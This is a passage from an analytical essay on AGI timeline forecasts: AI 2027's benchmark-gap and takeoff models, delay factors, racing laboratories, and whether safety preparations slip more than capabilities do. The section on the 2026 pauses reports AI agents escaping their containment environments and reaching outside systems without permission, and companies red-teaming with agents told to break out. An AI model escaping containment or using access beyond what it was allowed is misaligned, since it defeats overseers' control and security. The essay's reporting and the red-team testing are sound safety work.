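The assumption about acceleration moves Lifland's date by three years, while multiplying the 37-month wait by the thesis students' delay factor of 1.6 would add less than two years. Lifland's forecast is a trend forecast, but its date depends heavily on the threshold and the future shape of the curve, which the measured trend doesn't supply.

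### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

Lifland trusted the other model more. It begins with another trend forecast, of scores on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems from the 2025 forecasting survey. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past record scores, guessing that scores would level off at around 2.0. From this curve, they projected that AI would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, some time in 2026.

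An AI with that score would still be far from a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed its own estimates, points out in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that RE-Bench corresponds to writing about 500 lines of code in a controlled setting, which would take a skilled person about eight hours. The forecasters therefore listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the pace of progress in 2024.

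| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

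Lifland and Jurkovic had good data only for task length and for cost and speed. They estimated the other five gaps much less rigorously, partly from intuition. Lifland's and FutureSearch's totals differ by only one month on the two gaps with good data (25 and 26 months), but by 30 months on the other five (18 and 48 months). Nearly all of their disagreement is about steps they had to imagine, where the planning fallacy should distort estimates most.

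Applying the students' delay factor only to those five gaps, as recommended in the discussion of the 2023 debate, raises Lifland's total from 42.5 months to 53. But he had already allowed 5.5 months for anything overlooked, so some of the correction would count the same delay twice.

A critic quoted in the LessWrong post *Comments on AI 2027* doubts the whole method, arguing that people are poor judges of what a job requires, so forecasters keep finding new gaps after AI has crossed the ones on their list. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously remote from AGI, though the respondent conceded that people once thought chess required general intelligence. The objection is a good reason to make the "anything overlooked" row larger, but it doesn't establish by how much. Hyatt's chess forecast also shows that a listed gap can turn out not to matter.

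The last step allows for AI speeding up its own development. Suppose a gap would take *G* months at the ordinary pace, and the pace rises exponentially from *a* times normal to *b* times normal as the gap closes. The calendar time is then

*G* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make software research 8.5 times as fast. Software accounted for only about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest, so overall progress would be about 4.75 times as fast. With a starting speed-up of around 9%, the formula shortens his 42.5-month wait to about 20 months. In April 2025, nobody had measured a speed-up close to the one he assumed.

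### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

Speed-ups matter far more after that. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long human researchers alone would need for each later stage, with no increase in computing power for training, and then divides those times in the same way.

| Stage | Human-only time | Research speed-up during the stage | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
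| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| To an AI vastly better than the best researchers | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

In the forecast, more than a century of human work takes about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined the stages rather than extrapolating them from measured data, and their 80% interval for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million. They later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which they considered unavoidable given how little evidence there is.

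The result is very sensitive to the speed-ups. The formula gives about five years from superhuman coder to superintelligence if research can go at most 25 times as fast, and about 24 years if the limit is five times.

### Newman's objection and the reply

In April 2025, Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, made two arguments against the scenario. In one, he used Hofstadter's law as a prior (an assumption made before looking at the details) to argue that a plan with this many stages will probably run late.

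Newman's other argument was Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. However large *s* becomes, the part that stays slow sets a limit. For research to go 2,000 times as fast, everything that AI can't accelerate must fit into 0.05% of the original time, or a little over four hours for each year of work. That would have to cover every wait for an experiment to finish, a chip to arrive or a person to approve something. In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, Newman puts the speed-up at the end of the scenario at 2,500 times, a decade of progress every day or so. He also wishes the scenario said more about which activities make up AI research, since an AI would have to accelerate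 all of them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had allowed for this problem when they estimated the effect of a superhuman coder. They assumed coding would go about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only about five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Amdahl's formula gives that result when coding makes up about 81% of the work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also expected researchers to change how they work, whereas Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks. If coding took almost no effort, a company could give all its computing power to its most valuable project for a while, run smaller experiments, and stop failed ones early. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a rough range for each of these gains. The combined gain came to 5.8, which they rounded down to five.

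For the later stages, their answer depends on AI choosing experiments better than people do. A researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them, so the wait for each one matters less. Kokotajlo and Lifland found informally that AI researchers thought a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best would progress about six times as fast as one staffed by people at its median. They assumed that AI could improve on the best humans by much more than that.

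This answer is reasonable in principle, but the numbers behind it are weak. Eight people answered that survey. Another important input, how much research slows down with a tenth of the computing power, came largely from six AI safety researchers, with a further adjustment by judgment. When Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated each gain from a superhuman AI researcher separately and multiplied them, as they had for the coder, they got a speed-up of 417 times. They found this too high and used 25, which was close to the results of two survey-based methods. By their own reckoning, the method overshot by a factor of more than 16, so it can't establish a speed-up of 2,000.

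The forecasters also found a bottleneck that their models had left out until 2026, the time needed to retrain an AI after researchers find a better algorithm. Leaving out a necessary step is the mistake that Kahneman and Tversky described. Adding retraining time made the later stages somewhat slower, and the forecasters warned that they might have missed similar bottlenecks.

### How far behind the scenario is

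In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each measure, they calculated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. They put the overall pace at about 65%, and most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

The delay factor is 1 divided by the pace. The last column shows this factor multiplied by the 23 months between publication and the arrival of the scenario's superhuman coder.

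| Assessment | Pace | Delay factor | Superhuman coder, instead of March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 65% | 1.5 | March 2028 |
| Later in 2026 | 75% | 1.3 | Late 2027 |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | 1.1–1.4 | Mid-2027 to the start of 2028 |

These dates assume that progress continues at the same fraction of the planned speed. The forecasters didn't expect that, because companies can't keep increasing computing power and staff as quickly. At 65% of the planned speed, simple division moved the scenario's explosive year from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for this slower growth moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

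The average conceals large differences between measures:

- AI scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, compared with the scenario's 85%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario had the leading company reaching that value in June.
- The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a graph the forecasters had published, which contained an error.

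The forecasters averaged the predictions by category because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. Counting each prediction separately would have raised the average to 75%. In August they dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had been much too fast, so part of the apparent improvement since February comes from what they chose to count. Real changes also contributed. In comments on a later article at Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo said that AI companies' revenue had passed the scenario's prediction, and Lifland said that the companies' market value was about on schedule.

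The worst score was for the measure that matters most to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research. Its pace was only 17%. Newman emphasized this in his 2026 article, and Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of the shortfall came from a mistake about the starting point. Suppose they had thought that AI made research 30% faster in April 2025 and would make it 50% faster a year later, but the true figures were 10% and 30%. The speed-up grew by just as much as they expected, yet a comparison with the original starting estimate shows no progress at all. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

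If they are right, the error is closer to a fixed delay than to a constant slowdown. Progress that starts lower but grows as expected stays behind by about the same number of months, which is a reason to add time to this part of the forecast instead of multiplying its length. But they can't observe the speed-up directly, so their revised starting point is also an estimate. Surveys of researchers may exaggerate the speed-up. In an experiment by METR, the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slower.

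### Why early pace may not predict later stages

A reader of Newman's article remarked that *AI 2027* contains two stories. Until early 2027, AI improves quickly but in familiar ways. After that, it takes over its own development and progress accelerates. The forecasters have graded only the first story. Human researchers and larger computing budgets drive most of the progress in that story, so a match with real events is only weak evidence of whether research can later go 25 or 250 times as fast.

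Task length shows how a forecast of accelerating progress can look accurate at first even if it later proves too fast. In February, AI was slightly ahead of the forecast's typical run, which had an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's measurement in May was 3.1 hours. Reaching 120 hours from there by the end of the year would take 5.3 doublings, or one every six weeks. Stronger models have come out since May, but at the usual four months per doubling, AI would reach 120 hours in early 2028. That would be about 35 months after the March 2025 starting point instead of 21, which is more than a year late and a delay factor of 1.7.

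On the other hand, the acceleration may have begun. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year, mostly through the company's use of its own AI. That estimate measures something different from the scenario's figure, but it suggests that the speed-up is now much closer to the scenario than its score of 17% implied.

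Newman wrote that people who expect explosive progress and those who expect slower progress would make similar predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland thought useful evidence would appear earlier, although it probably wouldn't be obvious. The best evidence would be how much research speeds up as AI does more of it. If AI wrote a growing share of code but the pace of research didn't change, that would support Newman's use of Amdahl's law.

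### How the forecasters' dates moved

The authors have also changed their own forecasts several times. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the history up to January 2026. These are their personal medians for AGI, here meaning an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
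|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row subtracts the roughly 1.5 years by which they said their medians had moved. In the nine months between publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's date moved about two and a half years later, a slip rate of more than 3. Over the year to April 2026, the rate was about 1. Measuring only the 2025 slip gives a misleading picture of both men's forecasts, because Kokotajlo's date in April 2026 was almost the same as in 2021, and Lifland's had moved 27 years earlier.

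Several newspapers exaggerated that slip by comparing different kinds of number. Some compared the scenario's 2027, which was one of the most likely years, with Kokotajlo's new median. Others treated the result of running a model with Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's opinion.

The later dates had several causes. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because the argument about gaps after RE-Bench persuaded him. In November he said that events were going somewhat slower than the scenario. In July, Lifland moved to a later date after corrections to the timeline model and METR's finding that AI tools slowed programmers.

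Those corrections had little to do with events. In May 2025, after suggestions from a reader, Lifland changed how the models handled diminishing returns to research, among other things. His median output for the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the task-length model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the gaps model. These shifts of 15 to 18 months came within a few weeks of publication, before progress had time to fall behind the forecast.

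Lifland had partly protected himself against such mistakes. In April 2025, his personal median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than either model's output, because he allowed for the chance that the models were flawed or incomplete. This implied a wait about 1.4 times as long as the gaps model's. In August 2026 he said that the later date now looked more accurate. He still adds time to the output of the group's newer model, but less than before, because he thinks it has fewer simple errors. His adjustment is a good example of adding delay to a forecast because of a specific weakness in it.

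The main milestone in the newer model, from December 2025, is the automated coder, an AI that a company would give up its human software engineers to keep. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder, so a difference between the dates forecast for the two doesn't mean that the forecast has moved. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that only some of the model's settings come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

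In April 2026 both authors moved their personal medians for the automated coder earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded from METR's new task set and newly tested models that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. At a constant four-month doubling time, that change in his judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months.

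### A forecast from programmers' speed

In August the forecasters tried to rely less on that threshold. They began extrapolating how much faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. If programmers now work *u* times as fast, need to work *v* times as fast when the automated coder arrives, and *u* − 1 doubles every *D* months, the wait is

*D* × log<sub>2</sub>((*v* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *v* = 20 and *D* = 5, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. A 20-fold speed-up has a clearer meaning than a one-year time horizon, but the current speed-up is harder to measure than a time horizon. In a survey, Anthropic's staff put the current speed-up at 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from METR's research on programmers, would lengthen the wait to 44 months.

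The forecasters also tried extrapolating revenue, and all of Kokotajlo's methods gave similar dates, including the one that used the scenario's 75% pace. He became slightly more confident and set his date one month earlier than the model's. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the settings for each method and already had a date in mind. The group acknowledged that this could have biased them, though they had tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings.

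Since August, their forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no delay from governments or from companies that decide to slow down.

### How large a delay the record supports

So far, events have taken 1.1 to 1.5 times as long as *AI 2027* predicted, a little below the thesis students' factor of 1.6. The evidence is limited because it comes from one scenario, graded by its own authors, and covers less than a year and a half of events. Still, the delay is real and in the direction expected for a scenario written by imagining one stage after another.

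It is also far too small to move AGI by decades. To postpone the superhuman coder from March 2027 to 2050, the 23-month wait would have to be about 13 times as long. Even a wait 4 times as long, matching the delay in Simon and Newell's chess forecast, would postpone it only to late 2032.

A delay of decades would need a different explanation, such as a limit on how fast research can go. If waiting for experiments limited the research speed-up to five times, getting from the superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about 24 years longer, even if the coder arrived on time. Evidence about how AI research works could support that forecast, but the scenario's delay so far can't, because nearly all of it occurred while people were still doing most of the research.

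## Competing laboratories and the research pauses of 2026

*AI 2027* follows one fictional company, but several real ones are trying to build AGI, and it arrives when the first of them succeeds. Even if they run late by the usual amount on average, the fastest might still finish close to the date they all predicted. How much sooner AGI arrives because of competition depends largely on whether the same problems delay all of them.

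### The first to finish

Let *F*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) be the chance that laboratory *i* has built AGI by time *t*. If the laboratories' delays are independent, the chance that none of *n* laboratories has succeeded is

(1 − *F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*)) × (1 − *F*<sub>2</sub>(*t*)) × … × (1 − *F*<sub>n</sub>(*t*)).

This product shrinks quickly as *n* grows. If five laboratories each have a 20% chance of finishing by a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%.

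For delays, suppose that five laboratories all plan to finish on the same date, and that each has a delay factor with a median of 2. The logarithm of the factor follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about two-thirds of the factors between 1.2 and 3.3. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The first finisher's median factor takes three steps to work out:

1. At the median, there is a 50% chance that nobody has finished. Each of the five must then have a chance of 0.5<sup>1/5</sup> = 0.871 of being unfinished, and so a 12.9% chance of having finished.
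2. On a normal curve, 12.9% of outcomes lie more than 1.13 standard deviations below the middle.
3. That is 1.13 × 0.5 = 0.565 on the logarithmic scale, so the factor is 2 × *e*<sup>−0.565</sup>, or about 1.14.

A typical laboratory takes twice as long as planned, yet the first one to finish takes only 14% longer.

If the logarithms of the delays correlate at 0.8, a shared part accounts for 80% of the variance in each laboratory's logarithm, and a private part accounts for the other 20%. The private part has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.224. Competition reduces the first finisher's delay only through this private part. Among five laboratories, the smallest private part is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, which lowers the logarithm by 0.26. The first finisher's median factor is therefore about 2 × *e*<sup>−0.26</sup>, or 1.54.

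The same calculation for other numbers of laboratories gives these median factors:

| Laboratories | Independent delays | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

A laboratory with a two-year plan typically needs four years. The first of five such laboratories to finish needs 2.3 years if their delays are independent and 3.1 years if they are strongly correlated. Competition therefore removes nearly all of the delay in the first case and about half of it in the second.

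The example also assumes that the laboratories are evenly matched. If one has a four-year plan and the other four have eight-year plans, the median wait is about seven years, or 1.7 times the leader's prediction, even if delays are independent. Rivals that far behind do little to shorten the wait when the leader runs late.

### Parallel research and patent races

Richard Nelson argued in 1961 that when nobody can tell which design will work, it can be worthwhile to start several and drop the weaker ones once early results come in. He had in mind a single sponsor, such as a defense ministry, that sees all the results and moves money to the best design. Competing AI companies keep many results secret, and none can close down a rival's failing project. They therefore gain less from working in parallel than Nelson's sponsor would.

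Glenn Loury's 1979 model of a patent race is closer to AI. Each firm makes an initial investment that gives it a constant chance per year of making the discovery, and the winner takes the whole prize. If each of *n* firms has a yearly rate of success *h*, independent of the others, the chance that none has succeeded by time *t* is *e*<sup>−*nht*</sup>. The average wait is 1/(*nh*), so five firms take a fifth as long as one on average.

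That is an 80% reduction, compared with 43% in the example above. The difference comes from the constant rate, which lets a firm succeed on its first day. A company that must first build a data center and train a model cannot do that, so Loury's formula overstates how much rivals speed up AGI. He also found that each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows, although the discovery still comes sooner on average.

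In 1980 Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed firms that can speed up their research by spending more, and found that competition for a patent can make research faster than is worthwhile for society. In their analysis, only the winner gets the prize. An AI company that comes second can still sell its model, which may weaken the pressure to hurry.

The models also assume that one firm's resources do not reduce another's. If a laboratory's yearly chance of building AGI is proportional to its computing power, and five laboratories divide a fixed supply of chips equally, each has a rate of *h*/5 and together they are as fast as one laboratory with all the chips. Splitting the supply helps only if additional chips add less and less to a laboratory's chance, or if the laboratories try different ideas.

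### Why laboratories run late together

Chips are a shared cause of delay. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, five companies that run very large data centers own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A shortage at the factories that make the chips would slow all of their customers, but some more than others, since Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that China is more exposed to disruptions in the chip supply chain than the US. Electricity is another shared cause, because data centers on the same grid wait for the same power stations and transmission lines.

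Shared methods are a less visible cause of correlation between laboratories. Epoch AI found strong evidence that AI progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many companies now build such models. They gained the method's benefits at about the same time, and if it has a limit, they will probably reach that together too. Correlation can therefore make all the laboratories earlier than expected, as well as later.

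Some evidence suggests that the leading models lack the same abilities. Epoch AI gave six of them 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much background as a new employee would get and one attempt at each task. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that none reliably met the organization's standards. The leading companies' models did best on coding and data analysis and fell short on open-ended work such as designing informative experiments. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside four others, and again none met the standard. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, as Erdil thought possible in 2023, five companies without it are no closer to AGI than one, but they have more chances of finding it, and once one company has the idea, others usually learn of it.

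A country's regulations delay all the laboratories there but not those elsewhere, which matters because Chinese companies are close behind American ones. According to a Stanford University report summarized in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, models from the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart put the best model with freely downloadable weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the leading closed models.

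If only the American laboratories stopped, Chinese laboratories might need several months to catch up before they could advance the frontier. They might need longer if they have been relying on American work to learn what is possible.

Nobody has measured how strongly different companies' delays in reaching AGI correlate, so the 0.8 in the example is a guess. A correlation of zero is much harder to defend, because the leading companies use similar methods and depend on the same supply of chips.

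### Competition is already in the trend

Forecasts that extrapolate the performance of the best available model, such as those based on METR's time horizon, already include the effects of competition, because each new record comes from whichever company was ahead at the time. When one company's model is late and another's arrives on schedule, the record reflects only the second. Someone who extends this trend and then moves the AGI date earlier because several laboratories are racing has counted competition twice. Moving the date later to allow for mishaps that have already slowed the trend is the same mistake in the other direction.

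The first-finisher calculation applies to forecasts that start from one company's plan, such as OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028. A forecaster who doubles that company's remaining time should then consider whether someone else might succeed first. Forecasts of when anyone will succeed probably account for this already, at least in part.

The trend can mislead if the number of serious competitors changes. In the table above, going from five independent laboratories to ten lowers the median factor from 1.1 to 0.9, which is a one-time gain. If new companies kept entering the field during the years the trend covers, their arrival produced some of its slope, and that part will fade when the number of companies levels off.

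### How often the lead changes

The lead in AI now changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a count of these changes by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee. The count is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. GPT-4 led for about a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest in that period, for just over three months.

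If the leading model had never existed, the record would therefore usually have reached the same level within a couple of months. However, this comparison counts models, not companies, and a company sometimes overtakes its own leading model, so a company's lead can last longer than a model's. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart put both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169. Removing either Anthropic or OpenAI would have left the record unchanged, while removing both would have lowered it to 166, the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

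Such small gaps also suggest that the laboratories' delays are strongly correlated, so competition may not cancel them. If two laboratories from the example start with the same plan and their delays are independent, the slower one typically takes about 1.6 times as long as the faster one. With a correlation of 0.8, it takes about 1.2 times as long. If the faster laboratory reaches a milestone in three years, the slower one gets there almost two years later in the first case and about nine months later in the second. Apart from GPT-4's one-year lead, the gaps since 2023 have been much shorter than either of these.

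Companies that fall far behind drop out of the comparison, which makes the remaining ones look closer together than AI companies in general. Even so, the record fits a group kept at a similar pace by shared chips and quickly copied methods better than it fits several independent efforts. If so, competition would keep a setback at one company from delaying AGI much, but would do little to offset setbacks that affect the whole field.

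### The pauses of 2026

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 partly tested this idea. During training and testing, AI agents broke out of the environments meant to contain them and accessed outside systems without permission, and the companies running the agents stopped some of their work.

OpenAI stopped more work than the other laboratories. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first measures. In July, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way to run them fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately.

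On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as did other research and product work.

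The September pause was broader and followed a new incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after stopping. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted training.

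Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow its releases.

Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Two rivals therefore lost time in the same summer for much the same reason, an example of correlated delays. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected the problem to spread. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes him on the urgency of preparing for similar developments outside the company.

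The lost time is small compared with an AGI forecast. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning total 25 days, under 5% of an 18-month plan. The full delay was longer, because many kinds of work with its Astra models were still on hold in mid-August, and the company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". But even three lost months would lengthen that plan by only a sixth.

A pause at only one company would delay the first AGI even less. Suppose that OpenAI loses 25 days and four evenly matched rivals lose none. The pause delays AGI only if OpenAI would otherwise have been first, which has a one-in-five chance. The delay is then at most 25 days, so the average delay is at most five days. If all five companies lose 25 days, AGI comes 25 days later. This is one reason why the effect of safety problems on AGI dates depends on how many companies have them.

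Some of the new demands on computing power are permanent. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. If that ratio applied to all of a company's computing power, a sixth would no longer be available for research. A company whose computing power doubles every year would make up for this in about three months. Monitoring that uses a constant share of computing power is therefore more like a one-time delay than a lasting slowdown.

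### Whether the frontier slowed down

Companies kept releasing models throughout the September pause, since a company that stops training new models can still sell the ones it has finished. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 before opening it to the public on October 13. OpenAI itself released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

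In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The next table shows scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure. The score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and the others come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

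| Model | Company | Released | Score in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Early September | About 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September 22 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Early November | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 9 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 17 | About 62 |

The best score in the table rose by about eight points in under ten weeks, so progress at the frontier didn't stop. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed ahead of the others for up to seven weeks, close to the median in Epoch AI's count, although that count uses a different index.

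Which company leads depends on the test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding benchmark, 69.9% to 61.2%, but trailed it on a business-task benchmark, 51.4% to 53.9%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of 206 professional tasks, even though it is weak at software engineering.

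It is harder to tell whether the pauses slowed progress at the frontier. The Epoch Capabilities Index has a longer record, but its published scores don't form a consistent series across these months. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points below the same model's score in October. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, then changed how the index is calculated. Such changes are as large as the gaps between the leading companies, and could hide a slowdown of a few weeks or falsely suggest one.

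The November releases also came too soon to show the full effect, because companies train a model for months before selling it. As a rough indication, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two to seven weeks after it would have released GPT-6.1 Astra, depending on when in October it had planned to do so. That delay fits the length of the pauses, but GPT-6.2 Astra may be better than the model it replaced, in which case OpenAI lost less time than the dates suggest.

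Withholding a finished model delays public evidence of progress more than it delays AGI. When OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, it already had the abilities that its customers were still waiting for. A forecast of when someone first builds AGI depends more on whether OpenAI could keep training Astra's successors and using them in research, which it largely could not do from September 20 to October 1.

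## Alignment research and regulation: do they slip more?

Preparations for AGI can run late, just as AGI can. They include alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and laws on how companies may build and use those systems. If these preparations are delayed by more than AGI is, the world will be less prepared than planned when AGI arrives, despite the extra time.

### How delays change the margin

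Suppose that forecasters expect AGI in 6 years and that the preparations should be ready in 5. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If AGI has a delay factor of *k*<sub>A</sub> and readiness has a delay factor of *k*<sub>R</sub>, the margin between them is

6*k*<sub>A</sub> − 5*k*<sub>R</sub> years.

| Delay factor for AGI | Delay factor for readiness | AGI arrives after | Readiness comes after | Margin |
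|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.8 years | 6.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 1.3 | 2 | 7.8 years | 10 years | −2.2 years |
| 1 | 1.6 | 6 years | 8 years | −2 years |

Readiness comes first only if *k*<sub>R</sub>/*k*<sub>A</sub> is below 6/5, or 1.2. For other plans, the limit is the planned wait for AGI divided by the planned wait for readiness.

Suppose AGI is expected in 6 years and safety work is expected to be ready in 5. If both take 1.3 times as long, the one-year margin grows by about four months. If safety work were instead expected to take 7 years, the same factor would increase a one-year shortfall to 1.3 years. If both slip by the same number of years, the margin doesn't change.

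A one-year margin also gives less protection than it seems to, because both factors are uncertain. Suppose they have the same median and the same spread as in the example of the five laboratories. Readiness then comes first only about 60% of the time if the factors are independent, and about 72% of the time if their logarithms correlate at 0.8, since whatever delays one usually delays the other.

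### Why preparations might run later

If Kokotajlo was right that the planning fallacy applies to plans but not to measured trends, it should affect alignment research and regulation more than AI progress. Both depend on plans: a research program has a list of things to produce, and a law needs drafting, standards, inspectors and companies that know how to comply. The last row of the table shows the result if AGI arrives on trend while these preparations run as late as the students' theses.

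This asymmetry is an inference from the evidence on planning, but some authors support parts of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Sarma and colleagues write that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. They are concerned that AGI might come early, but their concern also depends on how long institutions take to prepare.

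Competition may widen the gap. AGI arrives when the first company succeeds, but safety may require every company that can build AGI to have good safeguards. In the example of five laboratories with independent delays, the first to finish had a delay factor of 1.1. The same calculation gives 3.5 for the last. If the delays have a correlation of 0.8, the factors are about 1.5 and 2.6. In both cases, the ratio of the last laboratory's factor to the first's is well above 1.2. Sharing safety techniques would reduce the ratio, because someone has to invent each technique only once, though every company still has to apply it.

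The main objection is that alignment has measured trends too. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. The graphs are fake, as the title says, and illustrate the author's intuitions. But if a measured trend covers part of the safety work, a forecaster shouldn't adjust that part for the planning fallacy.

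### OpenAI's four-year plan

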